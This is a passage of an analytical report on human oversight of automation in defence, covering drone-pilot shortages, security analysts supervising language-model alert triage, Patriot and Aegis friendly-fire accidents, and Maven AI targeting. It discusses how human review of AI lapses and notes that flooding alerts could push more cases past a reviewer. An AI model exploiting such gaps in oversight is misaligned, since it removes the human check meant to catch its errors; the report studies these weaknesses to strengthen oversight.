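| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to buy through existing contracts | They would speed up |
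| Political obstacles | Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | They would be among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and minerals | Output would rise, but shortages of key parts would remain |
| Testing and evaluation | A Navy drone helicopter needed six years of testing and development after its first flight | It would speed up, but commanders would still demand some reliability |
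| Integration complexities | Short courses may not produce effective pilots in sufficient numbers | They would remain |
| Oversight constraints | Commanders must approve the use of force | People would probably keep this authority |

Steckler puts training under integration, together with doctrine, unit structure, airspace, radio frequencies and supplies. He doesn't rank the eight steps strictly, but he calls integration "possibly the most challenging." He expects oversight to limit armed autonomous drones the most, because a person still has to approve the use of force. Other steps also depend on staff. For example, the Pentagon has cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%. Training more drone pilots would not replace testers or commanders.

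His recommendations emphasize people more than his list does. The first is to recruit and keep technically skilled people, in fighting units as well as headquarters. He notes that Army drone operators are enlisted soldiers who are paid less than pilots of crewed aircraft. The Army's new robotics technicians won't serve below brigade level, so squads will get their expertise only indirectly. He wants training pipelines as large as those for aviation or intelligence.

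The paper is based on interviews, examples and Steckler's own service, and it doesn't measure how much faster the military would adopt AI if any one bottleneck disappeared. Its main subject also differs from Merkl's. The technology for a small drone that must find and attack targets by itself is not ready, so training more people would not put it into service. FPV drones already work, but a lack of pilots can keep a unit that has everything else from using them.

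The shortage of pilots has its own causes. Gourgues needs more barracks beds, and Steckler reports that most Army training areas have no ranges where soldiers can routinely fly and crash drones. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told WHQR that the United States urgently needs drones for training. Training will therefore use up some of the 40,000 drones before the squads have pilots to fly the rest.

Steckler warns that there might not be time for any of this in a war. In May 2023 the United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and some of Ukraine's best pilots soon began training on them. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and during that time it suffered crashes linked to pilot error.

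## Workforce surveys: analysts who supervise AI in cyber defence

Drone crews have only begun to hand parts of their work to software. Analysts in security operations centres (SOCs) have supervised software for much longer, because a large network produces far more records than people can read. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) quotes a security chief whose organisation generates millions of log entries a day. Most of the evidence on whether there are enough analysts comes from surveys of analysts and their managers, many of whom work for private companies.

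### From alert to investigation

A SOC's software compares activity on computers, accounts and network connections with rules about what looks suspicious, and raises an alert when something matches. A first-level analyst then does triage, which means checking whether the alert is real, judging how serious it is and closing false alarms. If the alert seems real, the analyst escalates it to a more experienced colleague, who works out how the attacker got in and what they reached. The team may then lock an account or cut a computer off from the network.

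Senior analysts also look for attackers who have not triggered any alert, a practice called threat hunting. It is less common than waiting for an alert. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that 86% of respondents' security operations centres (SOCs) act on alerts from software on individual computers and 63% on evidence from threat hunting.

Triage depends on knowing what is normal in a particular organisation. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about an AI tool that kept flagging the company's nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the tool had no data showing that the backups were scheduled.

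The volume of such alerts is hard to establish. An often-quoted estimate from Vectra AI, which sells detection software, put the average at 4,484 alerts per team per day in 2023, of which 83% were false and 67% were ignored. If the ignored alerts were as likely to be false as the rest, the average team would leave about 500 genuine alerts unexamined every day. Either analysts are good at choosing which alerts to skip, or many of the genuine ones are trivial.

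### What the software does and what people approve

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including seven analysts, nine engineers and six managers or security chiefs. All had used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They described 15 uses for the models in a security operations centre. They considered language tasks the most practical, such as writing incident reports, summarising threat news and explaining logs from unfamiliar equipment.

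Most participants did not want a model to make security decisions without a person, but a few security operations centres (SOCs) had begun to automate some. One company with more than 150,000 employees uses a model to triage alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places too quickly for anyone to have travelled between them. Participants disagreed about letting software act on such alerts. One analyst considered automated responses too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument is weaker for a critical server, because shutting it down by mistake can stop the business.

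The organisation usually decides which steps need a person's approval. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber tools, and the European participants contradicted each other about what the law allowed. At one security operations centre (SOC), experienced staff check the model's output by hand. At another, two people must agree before the team adopts a new response plan.

Such rules can lapse without anyone changing them. The manager whose backups set off the alerts expected people to skip one review because the tool had been working well, then skip more, until "the LLM makes more and more decisions, and we are not even noticing it". In practice, a system designed with a human in the loop would then have a human on the loop, or nobody watching. Many SOCs appear to have no such rule. Of Crowley's respondents, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them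 part of a defined workflow.

Participants rated over-reliance on the model as a greater risk than the model's errors. They attributed over-reliance to time pressure, exhaustion and lack of expertise, among other things, and a few admitted that they did not always check the model's output. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Analysts used to waste time on false alarms, and now they worry that a model will dismiss a real attack and nobody will check.

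These opinions come from volunteers interested in language models, and many concern uses they had only imagined. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied actual use, examining 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in one SOC asked a model over ten months. According to Thurner and colleagues' summary, the analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were looking at, and 31% of the questions were about what a command does. They seldom asked the model to make high-stakes decisions.

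That is only partly reassuring. An analyst who asks the model what a command does, and closes the alert after reading that the command is harmless, has in effect let the model decide the case. The log of questions does not record how often this happened. Analysts also asked only about seven questions each per month, so the study is weak evidence about teams that consult a model on every alert.

### When the reviewer is too busy

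Newer tools investigate alerts themselves and write out their reasoning for a person to check. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, assume that this reasoning arrives faster than anyone can read it, which would make human attention the main limit on oversight. They object that the usual remedy, sending people only the riskiest cases, treats reviewers as equally able to review at all times.

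One example is a submarine sailor who runs the combat control system and, in the proposed concept, also watches a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices. A hostile connection may appear in the same list as a warning about printer software. Some alerts never clear because the way the system was installed causes them, so the sailor learns to ignore the display.

Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the sailor's workload from records that the submarine already keeps. More than 15 vessels nearby would count as high workload, for instance, and so would three manoeuvres within an hour. For each case, the software would then choose one of four actions:

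- handle the case itself and keep a record
- ask the sailor to check the riskiest step in its reasoning
- ask the sailor to check all of the reasoning
- send the case to specialists ashore, if the submarine can communicate.

The software would show the sailor fewer low-priority cases as their workload increased. The sailor could therefore see the fewest cases when an intrusion would do the most damage. To guard against that, the software would separately estimate exposure to attack and show more cases while outside connections were open. It would also include some routine cases to maintain the sailor's habit of checking.

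The paper describes a design and has no participants or results. Conklin and colleagues call it a hypothesis that a vessel's surroundings predict how well its crew reviews alerts, which is the paper's central claim. A high number of alerts is one of the things that lowers the estimate of the sailor's capacity, so an attacker who could flood the display with trivial alerts might cause the software to handle more cases without the sailor.

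### What the surveys asked

Two large surveys cover the analysts who supervise AI in cyber defence. ISC2, a membership organisation that also certifies cybersecurity professionals, published *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* in December 2025. The SANS Institute, which trains them, published Crowley's report in June 2026.

| | ISC2 | SANS |
|---|---|---|
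| Respondents | 16,029 people responsible for cybersecurity | 444 people in monitoring or security operations, and 69 security executives |
| Shortage | 34% say staffing is about right and 4% say there are too many staff | 14% name lack of skilled staff as the main challenge, more than name any other |
| Turnover | 75% expect to stay with their employer for a year, 66% for two years | No rate given |
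| Exhaustion | 47% often feel overwhelmed by their workload, 48% are exhausted by keeping up with threats and technology | No figure given |
| AI tools | 28% have integrated them into operations | 79% use them, 36% in a defined workflow |

Neither survey measures turnover. People may not stay or leave as they expect to, and those who have already left the field are unlikely to have answered. SANS asked what keeps SOC staff in their jobs, and respondents put meaningful work first (26%) and money fourth (14%). These are the opinions of people who stayed and their managers, and people who resigned might answer differently.

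Crowley gives a lot of weight to a disagreement about management. Among executives, 59% said that management pays close attention to hiring and retention in the SOC, compared with 32% of other respondents. However, the executives did not necessarily work for the same organisations as the analysts, and because there were only 69 executives, the 59% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

He also calls human capital "the binding constraint", because executives named it as the main limit on what they could fund. But he includes headcount limits and hiring freezes in that constraint, along with competition for experienced people. An employer that has frozen hiring would still be short of analysts even if thousands of good ones were looking for work. ISC2's results also suggest that budgets limit staffing. A third of respondents said their organisations lacked the budget to staff their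 teams adequately, 39% reported a hiring freeze and 24% reported layoffs. But 30% had trouble finding particular skills, so money is not the only limit.

Both organisations benefit from the conclusion that employers should invest in their staff's skills. In the SANS report, instructors comment on the results beside lists of the courses they teach. Sponsors have interests too. Dataminr, a survey sponsor, offers the report to potential customers on its page *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026). Swimlane's *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey* (2026) presents the findings as evidence of "the gaps that AI-powered automation is built to close". Crowley, however, writes that automation can help existing staff do more but does not replace the people who govern it.

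### The "workforce gap"

ISC2 used to publish a much better-known number, its estimate of the shortage of cybersecurity staff. It asked people how many such staff their organisations needed to be properly secure, estimated the total need from their answers, and subtracted the number already working in the field. For 2024 it estimated a need for 10.2 million people, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* reports that ISC2 estimated the workforce at 5.5 million, which left a gap of about 4.7 million.

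The gap measured how many more people teams thought they needed, rather than how many jobs were vacant. A team of ten that thinks it should have 15 people adds five to the gap, even if the employer doesn't intend to hire anyone. In 2024 the gap grew by 19%, while the workforce grew by only 0.1% and new job advertisements fell in the United States, Singapore and France. If the gap had consisted of unfilled jobs, advertisements would probably have increased too.

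ISC2 dropped its estimate of the workforce gap from its 2025 study, saying that respondents now considered skills shortages more pressing than staff shortages. MeriTalk reported that this was the first time ISC2 had declined to publish an estimate. Anyone who cites a current gap of nearly five million workers is therefore using the 2024 figure.

The size of the US Space Force's staff shortage depends on whether it is measured against required or funded positions. *Space Force needs to measure workforce needs* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports a GAO audit that found about 18,000 required positions, about 15,600 funded ones and 13,506 people assigned to them. The service is about 4,500 people short of its requirement, but filling every funded post would add only about 2,100. The requirement is uncertain, because GAO found that the Space Force has no consistent way of working out how many people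 it needs.

### Who learns if software does the triage

Most senior analysts start their careers in triage. By closing thousands of false alarms, they learn what their network looks like on an ordinary day. Critics argue that if software takes over this work, a security operations centre will save money on junior staff now but run out of senior analysts in a few years.

Some of Thurner and colleagues' participants share this worry. One analyst predicted a generation that relies entirely on language models and SOCs that could no longer function without them. Participants also believed junior analysts trust the models most, and some said only experts can reliably spot the models' mistakes. If they are right, Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies to SOCs too.

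There is little evidence that this is already happening. ISC2 warned in 2024 that there were too few entry points for new talent, but it linked the shortage to economic pressure. Crowley expects AI to change what employers look for in analysts, but says the change does not yet appear in hiring data.

AI tools may also help people learn. The security chief whose company automated the login alerts said that new staff in its Indian office, where turnover is high, now settle in much faster. A model writes training material for each skill level and generates new test questions, so nobody can pass by memorising old ones. An engineer elsewhere said that juniors can query a knowledge base, which leaves senior staff more time for other work. That could raise absorption capacity, although juniors may miss what a colleague would have told them unprompted.

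Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested the idea with 58 people, 34 of whom looked for fraudulent emails and 24 for network intrusions. Participants did better with a language model's help, and Tariq and colleagues also report a learning effect when participants later worked alone. But these were non-experts learning two tasks, and doing better immediately after working with a model is far less than becoming a senior analyst requires.

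Researchers could help settle the question by using employers' records to follow people hired into first-level jobs at SOCs that automated triage and at similar SOCs that did not. If the critics are right, the automated SOCs will hire fewer beginners and, a few years later, have to recruit senior analysts from elsewhere because they have nobody to promote. If the tools speed up learning, beginners there will reach senior posts sooner.

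Promotion data alone could mislead, because a SOC that is badly short of senior staff may promote people before they are ready. Researchers should therefore also have newly promoted analysts investigate planted attacks without the AI tool. They would have to allow for layoffs and hiring freezes too, which reduce entry-level hiring whether or not a SOC uses AI.

### Cuts and rehiring at CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads the defence of US civilian government networks and helps protect infrastructure such as power and water. Its staff fell from 3,387 just before President Trump took office in January 2025 to 2,389 in mid-December, according to a chart that a Democratic congressman entered into a hearing record. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026) reports that the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, gave similar figures.

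That is a loss of 29%, but Gottumukkala also told the hearing that attrition in 2025 was 7.5%. Both numbers can be right only if the 7.5% leaves out most of the departures, perhaps the buyouts. He said the agency had "the required staff" but would not say whether it had done a study to check.

In February 2026, Gottumukkala (2026) told Congress that CISA had 2,341 employees and warned that only 888 could work if DHS funding lapsed. After it lapsed, his successor, Nick Andersen, described receiving six resignations in one day from highly technical staff in areas such as threat hunting (MeriTalk, *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*). Though few relative to CISA's total workforce, six resignations could be a large share of one specialist team.

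By then the agency was trying to grow again. Andersen announced in March that it would hire more than 300 people, although the administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 posts. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearance in September. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the White House said in November that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more. Even if nobody else had left since February, 600 new people would bring the agency to only about 2,940. Many of the new hires would also need time to learn work that their predecessors had done for years.

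The effect on monitoring is much less clear. Andersen told Congress in March that CISA's capacity for critical work such as sharing intelligence was "becoming exceedingly strained", and that most of its proactive services had stopped or shrunk. But he was describing the shutdown, when the law kept about 60% of the staff from working, so his testimony doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier departures. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* quotes a former official as saying that with hundreds fewer people "we are undoubtedly doing less". The comment is plausible, but it doesn't identify an alert that nobody examined. In August five Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to investigate the cuts, acknowledging in their letter that "little is known" about the effects (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026).

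### Military cyber staff

Less information is public about the armed forces' own network defenders. GAO's audit of the Space Force identified cybersecurity and intelligence as the areas of greatest need, but the published account gives no separate vacancy figures for them. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*). It is unclear how many of these posts belonged to cyber defenders, and the watchdog found that the department had not assessed the impact of the cuts.

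Pay has also been uncertain. In October 2026 the Pentagon was days away from starting a new incentive scheme for cyber personnel, and leaders had warned subordinates that some would earn less. *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then let the services keep their old schemes for another year. More Air Force sensor operators reenlisted after the service introduced extra pay, so a cut could plausibly drive cyber specialists out. The services could check this by comparing reenlistment rates between people who stand to lose money and those who don't.

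### Whether short-staffed teams miss more attacks

In ISC2's survey, 72% of respondents agreed that cutting cybersecurity staff significantly increases the risk of a breach. About a quarter said that a lack of skills had led to oversights in their procedures, and a similar share said it had led to misconfigured systems. Respondents know their workplaces well, but they also have a personal interest in the size of their teams. Surveys also cannot measure missed attacks, which matter most here, because respondents don't know about them.

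Incident counts are no better. SOCs report them more often than any other measure, and 70% of Crowley's respondents use them. A team that loses half its analysts may record fewer incidents because it finds fewer, and an executive could mistake that for an improvement.

Crowley publishes one comparison that seems to connect skill with results. SOCs with skilled practitioners rated their technology at 2.76 on average, while less capable SOCs rated theirs at 2.14. But elsewhere in the report he attributes the same 2.76 to SOCs that collect all their data in one system, so it is unclear which groups he compared. The scores also measure how satisfied people are with their tools, not how many attacks they catch.

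A planted attack would give a better answer because the researchers would know it was there. Many SOCs already have access to "red teams", specialists who imitate attackers to find weaknesses. A red team could run the same harmless attack many times against one SOC without warning the analysts, while managers varied the number of people on each shift at random. The network and tools would stay the same, so any consistent difference in how often and how quickly the analysts noticed the attack would come from staffing. Running half the attacks with AI triage switched off would also show whether the software makes up for missing people or whether a small shift accepts more of its mistakes.

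## Accident reports: Patriot crews in 2003

An accident investigation covers one failure rather than a whole workforce, but it can show what a machine displayed, what its crew knew, and which earlier decisions left them little chance of catching a mistake. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is one of the best-documented cases. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

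### The system and its modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar tracks an object, and a computer classifies it by comparing its flight path with stored criteria. The classes include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

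*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of using the system. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to authorise each engagement, so the crew is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it, so the crew is on the loop. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers the lower, more crowded sky, where objects are easier to confuse. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step, so crews switched the mode on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley thinks its apparent success made the Army complacent, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly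 aircraft.

### Three incidents in eleven days

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

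The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the many contributory factors found by a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

| Factor | What the British board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were too broad for the threat from Iraq |
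| Rules of engagement | They did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, and practised on generic threats instead of false alarms |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace |
| IFF at the battery | Nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used |
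| IFF on the Tornado | It had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave the aircrew no warning |
| Routes and instructions | The return route took no account of the Patriot batteries, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading |

US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe) system and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

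Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. Nobody was hurt, but the incident shows that misidentification can endanger the Patriot crew as well as the aircraft.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the jet as a missile. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

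Hawley describes the order differently. After the Tornado's loss, batteries had begun to keep their launchers on standby, which let them stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. When the supposed missile appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

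Hawley adds that there was no Iraqi missile. Radar interference had produced a false track, and the Patriot missile's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead. Ding (2024) writes in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars can create such "ghost tracks" when they are close together and following the same aircraft. If that happened here, the same interference misled both batteries, so the second battery's report was not independent evidence.

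An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused any damage or deaths. For the friendly-fire incidents, the board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls:

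- The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's software, displays and largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, and operators had learned to trust the software.

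The imbalance between friendly flights and enemy missiles made the operators' job especially hard. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot missiles hit two of the aircraft, only one for every 20,500 sorties. But because there were only nine enemy missiles, two of the 11 targets that Patriot engaged were friendly.

About 60 Patriot fire units took part in the war and there were so few engagements that most crews had little chance to learn from experience when a classification might be wrong. They needed to learn this in training, but according to the British board, the training did not focus on false alarms. The laboratory studies of automation bias also suggest that people guard best against failures they have already encountered.

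### How the crews lost experience

Hawley argues that the Army weakened supervision long before the war. After 1991 it staffed its Patriot crews with less experienced people and trained them less. Training focused on certifying people to join a unit's crew rotation, and they qualified by carrying out set procedures correctly. An operator could pass without learning to question a classification that looked routine. The Army's board of inquiry later criticised this reliance on "rote drills".

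Army personnel practices also moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Faster turnover lowers the share of experienced operators even when the school trains enough people to fill every post, as in the theory section's hypothetical force. A count of vacancies would therefore not reveal the lost experience.

Hawley gives no figures for how long Patriot operators stayed. He describes crews with too little experience rather than too few people, so the case is evidence about a shortage of expertise.

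Vigilance was a problem as well as inexperience. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked after the war how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect this of anyone, and Bainbridge had argued much the same about industrial operators. Hawley also doubts that anyone knows what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision.

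He has an interest in this interpretation, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But he wrote that warning 11 years before the accidents, which makes it better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. The British board and the Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the system.

### Whether better crews would have held fire

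Ding puts more of the blame on the way the Army bought its software. Contractors built the system to fixed requirements, and operators could give feedback only near the end, when major changes were difficult. Testing had already shown that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the problem or added it to operators' training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk substantially, because they would still have had very little time and information.

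That seems too pessimistic about the Tornado. The British board found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, so the Patriot crew only had to wait. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have been more willing to wait. But waiting was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

Better equipment could have saved the Tornado as well. The board concluded that a reply from the aircraft's encrypted IFF would have prevented the misclassification and the engagement, even with the same Patriot crew. Since either better training or better equipment might have been enough, the accident does not show that training was the main cause.

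An experienced tactical director might have remembered that an automatic battery would fire as soon as its launchers were ready. But the standby procedure was at most ten days old, so nobody could have had much practice with it. An on-screen warning might also have prevented the mistake.

The investigations didn't compare experienced and inexperienced crews facing the same false track. To find out how much training matters, the Army could run both groups through simulated attacks that included a few misclassified friendly aircraft. It would have to count both the friendly aircraft that crews shot down and the real missiles they failed to engage.

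### What the Army changed

Hawley thinks the most important change after 2003 was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Trainees learned to query the system for evidence for or against a classification. Ding reports that the military also upgraded the software and adjusted the displays.

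But by 2017 the Army had not made its courses much longer or kept operators in their posts long enough to become experts. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. The crews had apparently learned to recognise the old failures better than new ones.

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force imposed a stricter safeguard by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that to be practical. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so the restriction did no visible harm. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

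In June 2025 American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian ballistic missile attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). Patriot had also handled ballistic missiles well in 2003, so this success does little to show whether crews have become better at recognising friendly aircraft.

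### The Navy's Aegis system

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Patriot with Aegis, the air-defence system on many US warships. Both systems can track and identify targets and fire without human input, but the Army and the Navy use them differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Hawley calls that mode mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence a decision. An Aegis crew can switch on automatic functions separately, for example letting the system send IFF queries within one area while keeping the decision to fire for themselves. The Navy also has several qualified sailors identify each radar track, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

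Navy training puts more responsibility on the operator too. A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty. It told crews to get as many air units as possible to check a contact that did not reply, but to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short. A crew that followed the manual might still have shot down the Tornado.

Kahn and colleagues don't compare accident rates, so they cannot show that the Navy's approach is safer. That approach has not prevented friendly fire. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both crew members ejected safely.

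### The USS Vincennes

The worst Aegis accident occurred on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, although Aegis had recorded it climbing. They decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

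Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes case to show that people who have learned to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under stress. The case is evidence against the idea that more human judgement would have prevented the Patriot accidents. However, the manual they cite to illustrate the Navy's scepticism dates from three years after the shootdown, so it is not direct evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned.

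It is also unclear whether the crew distrusted the machine. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding, describing the official investigation, makes the narrower claim that the system supplied the correct altitude. Its display did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings themselves. An engineer at the company that built Aegis had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this.

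Alternatively, Aegis may have changed the number it used to label the airliner and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard, correctly, that the Navy aircraft was descending. In that case, the crew believed accurate data about the wrong plane. Training them to trust the computer more would not have helped, but an alert about the changed number might have.

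### Systems that learn from data

Patriot classified targets by rules that engineers had written. Investigators could therefore compare the Tornado's flight path with the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and conclude that the criteria were too broad. A system that learns to recognise targets from examples has no such written criteria to inspect. Developers can test it to find conditions in which it fails, but they have a harder time working out why it made a particular mistake or making sure that retraining has fixed the problem. Instructors also find it harder to decide which failures a course should cover.

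Ding argues that older military software still offers useful lessons for AI, and that developers should involve operators from the start. His positive example is an Air Force tool for planning flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the number of flights overloaded it, its developers worked with users to make several fixes within 12 hours, though a planning tool is easier to change quickly than a weapon.

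The Patriot crews had little time to decide and little practice at recognising false alarms. Neither problem depends on whether engineers wrote the system's rules or the software learned them. Asking a second unit to confirm the target may not help if both units use the same trained model, because they could make the same mistake and take their agreement as proof.

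## Case reports: AI-assisted targeting with fewer people

People who choose targets for air strikes often have days to decide, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge one object. But they may have thousands of targets to judge, and an AI decision-support system can propose more targets than people could find unaided. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, developed with the software company Palantir.

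### From sensor data to a strike

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the exercises, staff find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard any they could not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire.

The table combines her account with details from Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The last column is an inference from the nature of the work.

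| Step | What the software does | Who checks | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Combines satellite, drone, radar and signals data and highlights possible targets | Intelligence analyst | Skill in reading images, and older images for comparison |
| Locate | Shows targets and friendly forces on one map | Analyst and targeting staff | Care that the coordinates match the object in the picture |
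| Filter | Drafts a legal justification | Military lawyer | Law of war, and facts about who uses the building |
| Rank and approve | Ranks targets and passes requests up the chain of command | Commander | Judgement of military value and danger to civilians |
| Assign and fire | Recommends a weapon | Targeting staff and firing unit | Knowledge of weapons and their effects |
| Assess the damage | Stores the assessments | Intelligence analyst | Skill in telling a destroyed target from a damaged one |

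Accounts differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and now used in Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranks the targets and drafts the legal justifications. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both may be right, because a model can rank targets it did not create.

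A moving missile launcher may have to go through all these steps within minutes, while a naval base can be on a target list for years. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the slower process, drawing on interviews with former military leaders. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. People review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a software comparison of old and new satellite images.

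Another procedure, target vetting, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. It is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. A lawyer and a commander could therefore both approve a target without anyone re-examining the original evidence.

Maven's identifications need checking. Military Times reports Pentagon data in which the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These percentages do not distinguish a missed launcher from a lorry wrongly marked as one, or show how well an analyst does with the software's help.

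### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American war in Iraq that began in 2003. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". If the comparison is sound, the corps did the same work with about one percent of the staff.

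Probasco cites no source for the comparison and does not define performance, which could mean targets per day, minutes from detection to strike or something else. The general who championed the project judged it by how efficient targeting was, which suggests speed rather than accuracy. Probasco relied largely on interviews with the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, so the figure may well have come from someone who helped build the system.

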